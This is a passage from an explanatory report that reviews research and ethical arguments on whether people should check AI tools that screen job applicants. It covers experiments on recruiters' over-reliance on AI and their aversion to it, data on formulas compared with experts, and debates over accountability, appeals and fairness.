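The same calculation for the weaker AI suggests that recruiters overrode 95% of its wrong recommendations and 31% of its right ones, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. These estimates are rough, because people who misjudged 28% of applications without help are unlikely to have caught 95% of the AI's mistakes. The results for the near-perfect AI are simpler evidence of algorithm aversion. Recruiters knew it was right more than 99% of the time but still rejected 15% of its advice. More experienced recruiters were readier to trust their own judgement with both tools, so they did worse than less experienced recruiters with the near-perfect AI and better with the weaker one.

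Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the stronger AI had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had been performing "well" and made "some". Any of those words might have changed how they behaved. Collins is more confident in the result on time. The post also quotes a popular account of the experiment from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In the paper's estimates, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with none, though the difference could be chance.

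The experiment predates today's LLM tools, which can give a fluent reason for each recommendation. Its results are therefore useful as history, but employers can't use them to predict how closely recruiters will check a current system.

### Professionals who distrusted the AI and still absorbed its bias

In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist an AI that they knew might discriminate. Their experiment, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, involved 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

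The "job" was to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. The applicants were members of the public who had already done this, so the researchers knew how well each had performed. The HR professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, using each applicant's sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. They earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. The bankers made similar choices about whom to lend to.

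A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Their screens also showed how each fact affected an applicant's grade, with plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female".

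The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when an AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion.

Yet this weak influence still changed who was chosen. Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair AI they had no such preference, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also tilted choices against Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, despite the warning and the visible plus and minus signs.

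The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians Italian ones, and these preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had a fair AI, a generic one or none. An employer that buys a fairer tool may therefore still get biased decisions from the people who use it. A summary by the European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

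The 55% here and the 90% in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues come from different tasks, which may explain the gap. The American participants chose between candidates of similar quality, so the advice could break a tie. The European professionals chose between people who differed in education, age and interview score, so they had other reasons to prefer one. They also worked in the field, had money at stake and knew that the AI might discriminate. Neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered most.

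In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, many of the reasons they gave had little to do with the software. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that nobody told them how their decisions turned out. Without that feedback, a reviewer can't learn which of the tool's recommendations to distrust.

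### Working recruiters who partly corrected the machine

Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging result among recruiters doing their ordinary work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, where Kaya works. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip before running their own searches. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

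The study's measure, like the adverse impact ratio, divides the rate at which women were recommended or contacted by the rate for men. The ratios below cover the 37,070 vacancies for which recruiters opened the recommended list.

| Group of candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list | 0.71 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Contacted after the recruiter's own search | 0.88 |
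| Everyone contacted | 0.85 |

If recruiters had simply contacted the people at the top of the list, the ratio would have been 0.71. They raised it to 0.79 by choosing among the recommended candidates, and their own searches raised it further. Both comparisons involve the same vacancies, so a different mix of jobs can't explain the increases.

For the other 21,695 vacancies, recruiters did not use the list and the ratio was 0.81. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced fairer results than either alone. That conclusion is less secure because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry or how hard the job seemed to fill. The gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may partly reflect which jobs they used it for.

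It's also unclear how the recruiters made the correction. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and sex in search results, so recruiters couldn't simply look for women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have wanted a more diverse shortlist, consciously or not. Another possibility is that the software learned a bias from decisions made when recruiters could still see names and photos, and that recruiters reading CVs without those details did not repeat it.

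The ratio was more equal among candidates the recruiters had examined more closely. It was 0.73 among everyone whose summary they saw, 0.78 among those whose full details they opened, and 0.85 among those they contacted. This doesn't prove that closer reading caused the improvement, but it's a reason to worry about time pressure. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and the researchers think this may explain why the ratios rose and fell from month to month.

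The largest correction at Jobindex came from people the recruiters found themselves. Reviewers who receive only the applications that passed a screen cannot do this. The study shows that recruiters made the results more equal for women and men, but it has no data on who was hired and does not show whether recruiters chose better candidates.

### How recruiters describe their own control

The experiments measured choices made in a set task. At work, recruiters also decide how much to check, and their employers influence that decision. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people involved in hiring in the US between September and December 2025, all of whom had used generative AI in hiring. Most were recruited through 560 LinkedIn messages, which led to 19 interviews, so they may not be typical. The study also relies on what people said about their work, not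 on observation.

Most of the recruiters felt firmly in charge, though their descriptions of the work often suggested otherwise. One used an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants. This recruiter moved them on to an interview "almost blindly" but still felt in control because "the bot is only gonna do what I tell the bot to do". Another used an AI filter for the first screen and saw no need to double-check the applicants it removed.

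A recruiter can also give up some control before seeing any recommendation by letting AI set the scoring criteria, even if a person gives each score. The study's interviewees used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides. One director of recruitment described a team that had used an AI-written guide without checking it properly. Its seventh item was something the interviewers had never asked about and should not have been scoring, and it led to inappropriate rankings.

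Summaries have a similar effect to recommendations. One recruiter had an AI tool summarise each interview and passed the summary to the hiring manager. A full transcript was available but very rarely read, so the manager usually made the final choice using a summary that neither of them had checked against what the candidate said.

Other recruiters used AI for what seemed like minor help. One asked ChatGPT for the percentage match between a CV and a job description and called the result a helpful tip. The European experiment suggests that even advice people mostly disregard can influence their choices.

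Managers' expectations make it harder for recruiters to slow down. One interviewee's company had set a goal of using AI to be more productive the following year, and leaders had told every department to find ways to use it more. Other interviewees saw colleagues filling vacancies faster with AI, or felt overwhelmed by applications that jobseekers had written with it. A recruiter in that position may be free to override the software, but doing so usually requires reading the application, which takes the time the software was supposed to save.

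Some recruiters responded to the flood of polished applications by trusting documents less. One had become suspicious of any CV that matched the job perfectly, and another treated words in bold as a "yellow flag" for AI writing. Several relied on gut instinct or a sense of who would fit the company's culture. This leads recruiters to override the machine's recommendations, but the overrides are not necessarily good. Applicants who write their own CVs can also use bold, and "culture fit" has long been a way for bias to enter hiring. One recruiter said that personal bias ran through all of the company's hiring.

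Following the machine's recommendation sometimes counteracted a recruiter's prejudice. One chief executive was against hiring an applicant because someone on the team already knew her. ChatGPT shortlisted her, she did well on a take-home assessment, and the company hired her. The assessment result gave the chief executive a reason to follow the recommendation without having to trust the AI.

Recruiters may also lose the ability to form an independent view if they stop using it. One interviewee no longer wanted to read full CVs and compared the task to reading a book. Two recruiters who used AI to research technical jobs and write screening questions knew they were learning less about those jobs as a result. A junior recruiter was trying to rely less on ChatGPT for fear of being unable to do the job without it. Surati and colleagues found this loss of skill most severe among junior staff,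 who may have had little practice at judging applicants before they began using AI.

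## Whether human judgement improves the choice of candidates

A reviewer can resist a machine's recommendation and still choose the wrong person, so studies of whether review improves hiring have to check whether the people chosen perform well, stay in the job or at least impress the next interviewer. In most of these studies, people with the final say chose less accurately than a good test or formula would have alone. A human opinion can still improve the choice if it adds information the score lacks and the employer gives it a sensible weight.

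### What reviewers know and how they use it

Reviewers know things that are not in the data. A ward manager may know that a nearby hospital closed its children's unit last spring, which would explain a paediatric nurse's recent gap in employment. Reviewers can also make sense of an unusual career, such as an army medic who retrained as a midwife, and spot an impossible claim, such as ten years' experience with a records system that is six years old. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) cites research which found that expert reviewers of scientific proposals noticed quality that CVs and other measures did not capture.

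The case against reviewers is that they use their knowledge inconsistently. Suppose a recruiter rates 200 nurses, and a statistician builds a formula from the average weight the recruiter gave to experience, qualifications and references. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, review research showing that such a formula consistently predicts better than the person it copies. The formula has no information the recruiter lacked, and its only advantage is that it applies the same weights to everyone. The recruiter's hunches about when to give one nurse's references extra weight are usually wrong.

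Avery and colleagues found signs of this inconsistency among the recruiters who scored their recorded interviews. A recruiter's score for the first answer correlated at more than 0.80 with the score for every later answer, compared with about 0.5 for the software. The recruiters' later scores barely improved predictions of who would find a new job, which suggests that the recruiters had made up their minds after the first answer. Their scores also changed with the time of day, starting low in the late morning and rising around midday. Each recruiter received about 250 interviews in random order, so differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain this pattern.

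### Formulas against experts

The 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues is the best-known comparison of formulas and experts in selection. It combines 25 samples of workers and students from 17 studies. In each, researchers used a formula to predict how well people would do, and experts made their own predictions from at least roughly the same information. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and outcomes at work.

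| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, stricter estimate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

A formula fitted to one group of people usually predicts less well for another, and the stricter estimate allows for this. On that estimate, the formula's validity was still more than 40% higher than the experts' for job performance, but it had no advantage for advancement.

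The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and in many cases they had more information than the formula. In Feltham's 1988 study of 141 people, for example, an equally weighted sum of scores on a set of assessment exercises predicted job performance with a validity of 0.28. A group of assessors who had the same scores, plus the results of an ability test, predicted it with a validity of only 0.16.

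Defenders of expert judgement reply that people can adapt when jobs change, while a formula goes out of date. Kuncel and colleagues answer that the basic demands of jobs have been quite stable, and that a formula with somewhat wrong weights still works as long as no factor that used to predict good performance starts to predict poor performance. That answer is less reassuring when a factor stops being informative, as a well-tailored CV may have done now that applicants can get one from an LLM. But recruiters who were impressed by tailored CVs would also have to change their habits.

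These results don't show that employers should remove people from hiring. Many of the formulas combined scores that people had given in interviews and exercises, and Kuncel and colleagues conclude that experts are good at collecting information but poor at combining it. The studies date from 1943 to 2003, long before LLMs, and the formulas typically used tests and exercises designed for selection. The studies therefore don't establish a validity of 0.40 for a tool that scores CVs by their resemblance to a job advert.

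Employers have largely ignored the finding. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) describe it as robust but note that practitioners seldom combine information by formula. In a 1987 survey cited by Kuncel and colleagues, only 2% of people who carried out individual assessments relied on a formula alone.

### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Hoffman and colleagues studied what happened when managers at 15 companies could overrule a hiring test. The companies employed people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. They introduced an online questionnaire about skills, personality and how applicants would handle situations at work. It rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the rating and could hire whomever they liked.

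The main outcome was how long people stayed, which mattered to these employers because the typical worker spent several weeks in paid training and left after 99 days. The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, so managers who had the test chose better than those who relied only on interviews and CVs.

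The researchers then looked at overrides. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired, and divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow applicant was hired ahead of three greens, which makes three exceptions. The most the manager could have made, by hiring both reds and a yellow, is

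2 × (5 + 2) + 1 × 5 = 19,

so the exception rate is 3 ÷ 19, or 16%. The real average was 22%.

Among the 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% less time in the job. The test also lengthened stays less where managers overrode it more often, by about 9% where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average, compared with about 25% where it was average.

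The researchers had hourly output for a quarter of the hires. Among these, they found no evidence that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, as they might have if they were giving up some loyalty to get faster workers.

Another objection is that some of these managers may have had unusually weak green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer. Greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that difference could be due to chance.

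The study did not assign managers at random to follow or ignore the test. It also has no record of job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would appear to have overridden the test. The result held when the researchers counted only cases with enough green applicants to fill every job, which makes this explanation less likely. The result describes overrides on average, so some may still have been right. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' own judgement may be worth more in complex, skilled jobs. The workers in their data did one simple task alone, and the managers who hired them generally did not supervise them.

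### An experiment with CV screening

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) compares software with recruiters who read the same CVs. A large company hiring software engineers used methods that predate LLMs to train a model on four years of past applications to predict who would get an offer. The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved about 800 whose predicted chance of an offer was at least 10%.

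Half of the 800 were randomly selected for an interview whatever the recruiters thought, and the other half went through the usual human screening. The interviewers did not know about the experiment. Comparing the two halves shows how well candidates did when the software chose them but recruiters would have turned them down.

About 37% of those applicants passed the interviews. They were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the software and the recruiters chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. This measure is crude, but the company did not reward people for it, and colleagues reviewed each contribution.

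The gains came from applicants whom human review might be expected to help, who tended to lack an elite degree, previous experience or a referral from an employee. Recruiters had usually rejected similar applicants, but not consistently. The past data therefore included some who had got through and done well, and the model learned from them. A nurse with an unusual career can't assume, then, that a person will judge it more generously than software would.

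Cowgill also asked recruiters to rate the approved applicants in the half that received automatic interviews. The ratings predicted interview success to some extent, but added no predictive power once the software's score was accounted for. The recruiters already knew that the software had approved these applicants, which may have made their ratings less informative. They agreed with its choice 85% of the time, compared with 60% for recruiters who did not know it. The result therefore can't show what independent ratings would have added.

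The experiment provides unusually good evidence because it used random assignment and real jobs. But it covers only one job at one company, and the March 2020 draft is unfinished, with some figures missing. The model was trained to predict success in the same company's interviews, so the results on job performance matter more than those on passing interviews.

### When a second opinion helps

An employer can use a screening tool and a human reviewer together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people and AI working together with each working alone, across many kinds of task. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while combinations did better at creating content.

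Combining people with AI tended to produce better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI to begin with, but giving people the final decision tended to make results worse when the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI was right 73% of the time alone and less often when people made the final decision.

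Vaccaro and colleagues drew on 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most predate the wide use of LLMs. Their comparison is also demanding, because a combination of people and AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than people alone. An employer that would otherwise use only recruiters might be satisfied with that result.

A standard formula shows how much a second opinion can add:

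R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²).

Here r₁ is the tool's validity, r₂ is the reviewer's validity and r₁₂ is the correlation between their ratings. R is the validity of the best weighted combination of the two. Suppose the tool has a validity of 0.40, the reviewer has a validity of 0.30, and their ratings have a correlation of 0.30. Then

R² = (0.16 + 0.09 − 0.072) ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.196,

so R is about 0.44. The reviewer is less accurate than the tool but still improves on it, because the reviewer notices some things the tool misses. In a simple statistical model, the benefit over choosing people at random increases in proportion to validity, so the reviewer adds about a tenth to it.

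Now suppose that seeing the tool's score makes the reviewer agree with it much more, raising the correlation to 0.80, but leaves the reviewer's own validity at 0.30. Then

R² = (0.16 + 0.09 − 0.192) ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.161,

and R is about 0.40, the same as for the tool alone. The employer has paid for a review that adds nothing.

Those figures assume the employer gives each rating the best possible weight. The table shows the results for other weights when both ratings are on the same scale. The tool alone would score 0.40 throughout.

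| Correlation between tool and reviewer | Best weights | Equal weights | Reviewer counts four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

With a correlation of 0.30, a plain average is nearly as good as the best weights. But a reviewer who mostly follows their own opinion gets a worse result than the tool alone, even though that opinion contains useful information that could improve on the tool.

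A reviewer whose ratings closely match the tool's can still contribute useful judgement. If a reviewer forms a separate opinion first and then averages it equally with the score, the resulting ratings correlate at about 0.80 with the tool's. They have a validity of 0.43 because they still include the separate opinion. A reviewer who reads the score first and looks for reasons to support it may agree with the tool just as often and contribute nothing. An employer can't distinguish these two reviewers by their final ratings alone, so it would need to know what each of them thought before seeing the score.

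Forming a separate opinion isn't enough if the opinion is poor. A reviewer adds something useful only when r₂ is greater than r₁ × r₁₂. Avery and colleagues' data come close to that limit. The recruiters' interview scores and the software's had a correlation of 0.43. The software's scores explained 2.0% of the variation in who had a new job or role a year later, and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6%. These figures correspond to validities of about 0.14 and 0.08, and the formula then gives

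R² = (0.020 + 0.006 − 2 × 0.14 × 0.08 × 0.43) ÷ (1 − 0.43²) ≈ 0.020.

The researchers found the same when they used both sets of scores, which together explained 2.0%. The recruiters' opinions added almost nothing. When they instead combined the software's interview scores with its separate scores for the applicants' CVs, the figure rose to 3.0%, so scoring the CVs added more than having recruiters also assess the same interviews.

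All of these percentages are small, but this is the most recent direct comparison of recruiters and software, using interviews from 2024, and its results are consistent with the older research. It also suggests that a reviewer could be more useful by calling a former manager or asking the nurse about the gap than by rating a CV that the software has already scored.

There is much less evidence on LLMs in ordinary recruitment. Recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues reported only marginal gains in efficiency, and the researchers concluded from these interviews that the tools had not transformed the quality of the people the recruiters placed. None of the studies above measured the job performance of people chosen with an LLM's CV score and a human review, so the size of any benefit from reviewing the output of today's tools is unknown.

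### Why employers rarely find out

An employer's own records can't show whether human review improves hiring, because they don't show how the applicants its reviewers or software rejected would have performed. Suppose a tool recommends 100 applicants, a reviewer rejects 40 of them, and the employer hires the other 60. A year later, 45 of the 60, or 75%, are doing well. The employer can't tell whether the reviewer improved on the tool's recommendations without knowing how the 40 rejected applicants would have done.

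Whether the reviewer improved the choice depends on how the 40 rejected candidates would have performed. If only 12 of them would have done well, hiring all 100 would have given a success rate of 57%, so the reviewer raised the rate by 18 percentage points, to 75%. If 30 of them would have done well, the rate would have been 75% without any review, and the reviewer reduced the number of good employees without raising the success rate. The employer's records would be the same in both cases, because they don't show how rejected candidates would have performed.

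Cowgill avoided this problem with an experiment in which some applicants were interviewed at random, regardless of what recruiters thought. Avery and colleagues avoided it by looking up applicants on LinkedIn, whether or not anyone had shortlisted them. Hoffman and colleagues could include in their comparison some people whom managers had passed over, since those people were hired later. The last two methods are cheaper than an experiment, but LinkedIn shows little about the quality of someone's work, and applicants who are hired later may differ from those who never are.

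Removing people from screening could make the problem worse. Inconsistent human screeners let through some applicants whom a strict rule would reject, and those applicants' later performance shows whether the rule was right. Cowgill points out that software that decides every case the same way may remove this source of information. A hospital whose tool rejects every nurse with an eight-month employment gap could get the same information more efficiently by interviewing a random sample of those nurses.

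Interviewing candidates at random is much safer than hiring them at random, because the hospital can still turn down anyone who does badly. But the hospital then sees only the successful interviewees at work, which limits what it can learn. The most serious failures are also rare, so a hospital might have to wait years for enough cases to show whether review prevents dangerous hires, while a call centre can measure staff retention within months. The evidence on overrides and CV screening comes from simple service work and software engineering, where results are easy to count, and it may not apply to a hospital ward or a child-protection post.

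## Ethical arguments for and against human review

An employer might owe applicants human review even if it doesn't lead to better hires, just as a court owes a defendant a hearing even when the evidence looks overwhelming. Defenders of review argue that applicants deserve to be considered as individuals, that someone must be able to explain the decision to them and answer for it, and that they need a person to appeal to. Only the argument about appeals clearly supports having a human reviewer, and that reviewer would act after the first screen.

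### Being considered as an individual

Suppose a hospital rejects a nurse with an employment gap of more than six months because nurses with such gaps have, on average, done slightly worse in the job. This nurse's skills may be current, but the hospital has judged them by how other people performed. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) gives a similar example of an employer that rejects a smoker because smokers are less productive on average. If it is wrong to judge applicants this way, it is wrong to use any tool that learns from past applicants, however accurate, because all such tools generalise.

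The philosopher and legal scholar Frederick Schauer replies that people generalise too. A recruiter who sees the gap and worries about rusty skills is also thinking of other nurses. The law professor Aziz Huq notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which deals mainly with decisions by the state, that a machine can use evidence about the individual and a person can rely on statistics. The fault in the nurse's case is that the rule looks at only one fact. Software that read the whole CV and the nurse's explanation would consider more about the nurse than a recruiter who gave the file 20 seconds, as many did in Dell'Acqua's experiment.

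Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that flaws in human judgement are not enough to justify automating decisions about people, because these decisions involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq also thinks machines are unsuited to ethical decisions. A nurse might apply to a hospital after a gap in employment spent caring for a parent. Whether such a gap should ever count against an applicant is a moral question, but the hospital can answer it when it writes its screening rules, and the answer then applies to everyone. If the hospital leaves the question to reviewers, the nurse's chances depend on who opens the file. Circumstances that nobody writing the rules could have foreseen are a better reason to involve a person.

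A human judge also may not always show more respect than a machine. Huq points out that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger rank you in a hurry, perhaps after taking a dislike to you, and suggests that an impersonal machine may sometimes protect dignity better. Huq's examples, such as a therapy chatbot and dating algorithms, are not closely related to hiring.

In *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice*, Bhargava and Assadi (2024) defend human involvement while accepting that interviewers predict job performance poorly. They cite research in which interview-based decisions explained at most 10% of the variation in performance. But they argue, drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that choosing whom to work with has a value of its own, which an employer would lose by leaving the choice to an algorithm. This is a good reason for ward staff to interview a nurse who would join them,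 but it only weakly supports having a recruiter read 1,000 CVs from applicants the recruiter will never work with.

### Being given reasons

Giving someone a reason for a rejection treats them as a person who can understand it and argue back. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, list three practical uses of giving reasons: helping to expose forbidden grounds such as race, showing people what they could improve, and letting them correct mistakes. A nurse who learns that the hospital thinks their licence has expired can send proof that it hasn't.

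All of these uses require the stated reason to be the real one, but they don't require a person to have made the decision. A knockout rule easily meets this condition. An LLM may not, as happened with some LLMs in the experiment by Castleman and colleagues when they preferred one of two equal candidates and gave "better formatting" as the reason.

A human signature doesn't guarantee that the signer reached the decision for the reasons given. The Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise each draft, and the department would investigate the discrepancy whenever a referee made a revision. Five minutes is hardly enough to work through a hearing transcript and the evidence independently, and disagreeing creates more work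 than agreeing. The claimant would receive reasons signed by an official who might never have reasoned that way. A recruiter who signs rejection letters written by an LLM is in the same position.

Huq argues that machine decisions rest on human reasons, which people supply when they choose the training data and decide what the tool should predict. That helps an applicant only if the employer can explain those choices. For example, an employer could say that its tool predicts who will get through its interviews, and a rejected applicant could dispute that choice.

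An employer's true reason for rejecting someone can still be silly. Creel and Hellman imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that this doesn't wrong the other applicants, because nobody has a duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. Racial discrimination does wrong applicants, and perhaps breaking a promise to them does too. If a hospital's advert listed its criteria but its software also applied an unadvertised rule against employment gaps, a nurse who spent an evening on the application may have a fair complaint. A public hospital or an aid agency also has duties to the people it serves, so a silly rule that turns away good nurses can wrong patients even if it doesn't wrong the nurses.

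### Someone to answer for the decision

When screening software rejects a good applicant, a person should have to answer for the mistake, because nobody can discipline software or make it apologise. Assigning a reviewer to every decision seems to guarantee that someone will.

The reviewer may be the wrong person to blame when automated screening goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can be blamed for an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the nearest human operator. The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* gives the examples of the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber car.

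A recruiter who has four hours to approve 850 rejections can spend about 17 seconds on each. The recruiter probably didn't choose the vendor, set the threshold or decide how much time to allow. Yet if a rejected applicant complains, the employer can point to the recruiter's approval, and the vendor can say that the employer promised human review.

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that such policies can make matters worse. People often can't do the checking these policies require, so the promise of oversight creates a false sense of security and makes flawed tools look legitimate. The policies also shift responsibility from vendors and the officials who chose the tool to frontline staff. One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as it was not the deciding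 factor. A judge can meet that condition without anyone showing that the score is accurate.

Defenders of review can reply that a weak check is better than none, and that some reviewers correct the machine, as Jobindex's recruiters partly did. This reply is fair if the employer would have used the same tool anyway. Green's objection matters most when the promise of review persuades an employer to buy a tool it would otherwise have tested properly or rejected.

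Green would instead require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. A private employer has no electorate, but it can make a senior manager answerable for the tool and its test results. That manager can change the threshold, which a recruiter reviewing rejections usually cannot do.

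### Someone to appeal to

Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Every screening tool makes errors, and applicants often know facts that would reveal them. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) therefore argues that people need an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to general regulation.

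Huq is unconvinced even by Taylor's case. Huq thinks the important question is whether the system was flawed, since even criminal courts accept that they will sometimes convict an innocent person. A human reviewer could increase total errors, and the reviewer's time might do more good if used to test the tool. At three minutes each, rereading all 850 rejected applications in the earlier example would take 42.5 hours and could help at most 30 strong applicants. If the hospital used those hours to find out whether nurses with gaps do worse, it could help applicants for every later vacancy.

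Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning a decision from a tool that has sound training data and meets common industry standards. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) is equally critical of that right in European law, concluding that it has "failed on all counts", from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity.

These criticisms apply more strongly to reviewing every rejection than to hearing appeals. Someone who appeals often knows of a specific mistake, so the reviewer starts with new evidence instead of rereading the same CV. One appeal can also help other applicants. If the nurse shows that the software misread a licence date, the hospital can look for the same error in other rejected applications. But many applicants never appeal, so the hospital still needs to test the tool for errors that nobody reports.

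Software could reconsider an application once the licence date was corrected, but a nurse who asks the hospital to overlook a gap spent caring for a parent needs someone with the authority to make an exception. That person need not take part in the first screen but must act before the hospital fills the job. In lending, Lyons and colleagues found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

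An employer could avoid the delay by letting applicants choose a human assessor from the start. But Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains that the choice itself gives the employer information, because applicants tend to pick the method they expect will make them look stronger. An employer might then draw conclusions about a deaf applicant who asked for a human interviewer only because the software couldn't understand them.

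### Why a machine might be fairer, and when it isn't

Some of the best arguments against human review are about fairness to applicants. The recruiters studied by Avery and colleagues gave different scores at different times of day, and the employers studied by Kline and colleagues contacted fewer applicants with Black names. A well-built tool can apply the same standard all day. An employer can test it on thousands of paired CVs before using it, and correct a fault for all later applicants at once. In Cowgill's experiment, human screening would have turned away good engineers who lacked an elite degree or a referral.

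Preferring human decisions to automated ones can therefore harm people. Huq cites Flint, Michigan, which gave in to community pressure in 2018 and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

This argument supports only tools that an employer has tested and found consistent. Some tools on sale would fail, since identical CVs received different scores in Privacy International's test. Consistency also creates a danger when many employers use the same tool. A manager with a shoelace rule denies an applicant one interview, but a popular tool with that rule could shut the applicant out of most jobs in a field.

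Creel and Hellman think the real wrong is this exclusion from many opportunities. It can happen even when a tool passes every standard test of fairness between groups, because the people it keeps rejecting may share no protected trait, such as race or sex. It can also happen when employers use different tools trained on similar data, and the repeated rejections in the pymetrics records suggest that this risk is real. Some of this exclusion might be justified, but only if the criterion is useful.

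Their remedy is to add randomness. Suppose 1,000 people apply to each of ten employers, and ten of the applicants are strong. Tool A finds all of the strong applicants except Juan, tool B finds all of them except Alice, and neither makes any other mistake. If every employer uses tool A, Juan is rejected ten times. If each employer instead picks one of the tools at random for each application, Juan's chance of ten rejections is

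0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about one in 1,000.

The employers still make ten wrongful rejections on average, but Juan and Alice now share them. Juan might resent losing a job to a coin toss, though people often regard lotteries as fair. Randomness also reduces accuracy if one tool is clearly better than the other.

Creel and Hellman describe a human reviewer as just a second way of classifying people, which more software could also provide. Still, ten recruiters who each read the rejected applications would make different mistakes, which is an ethical reason to value human judgement even when each recruiter is less accurate than the tool.

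### What applicants consider fair

Applicants can misjudge whether a hiring process is fair. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) gave every participant in a simulated AI interview the same negative decision and examined how the interviewer's on-screen appearance shaped their sense of fairness. Because the decision never varied, the test could show an effect of appearance on perceived fairness but not on hiring outcomes.

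Findings are mixed on whether people see AI decisions as fairer than human ones. Kaya and Bogers cite one study in which employees judged AI performance evaluations to be fairer and more accurate than the average manager's, and another in which people rated AI hiring decisions as fairer than human ones. They also cite research on CV screening that found the opposite. In a loan scenario tested by Yurrita and colleagues, adding a human supervisor to an AI decision made no difference to how fair people thought it was.

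The most detailed recent evidence comes from Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They showed 1,919 US jobseekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which of each pair they would rather be assessed by. The researchers randomly varied six features of the systems to estimate how much each one raised a system's chance of being chosen.

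| Feature | Increase in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a person decides (compared with AI deciding alone) | 28.7 |
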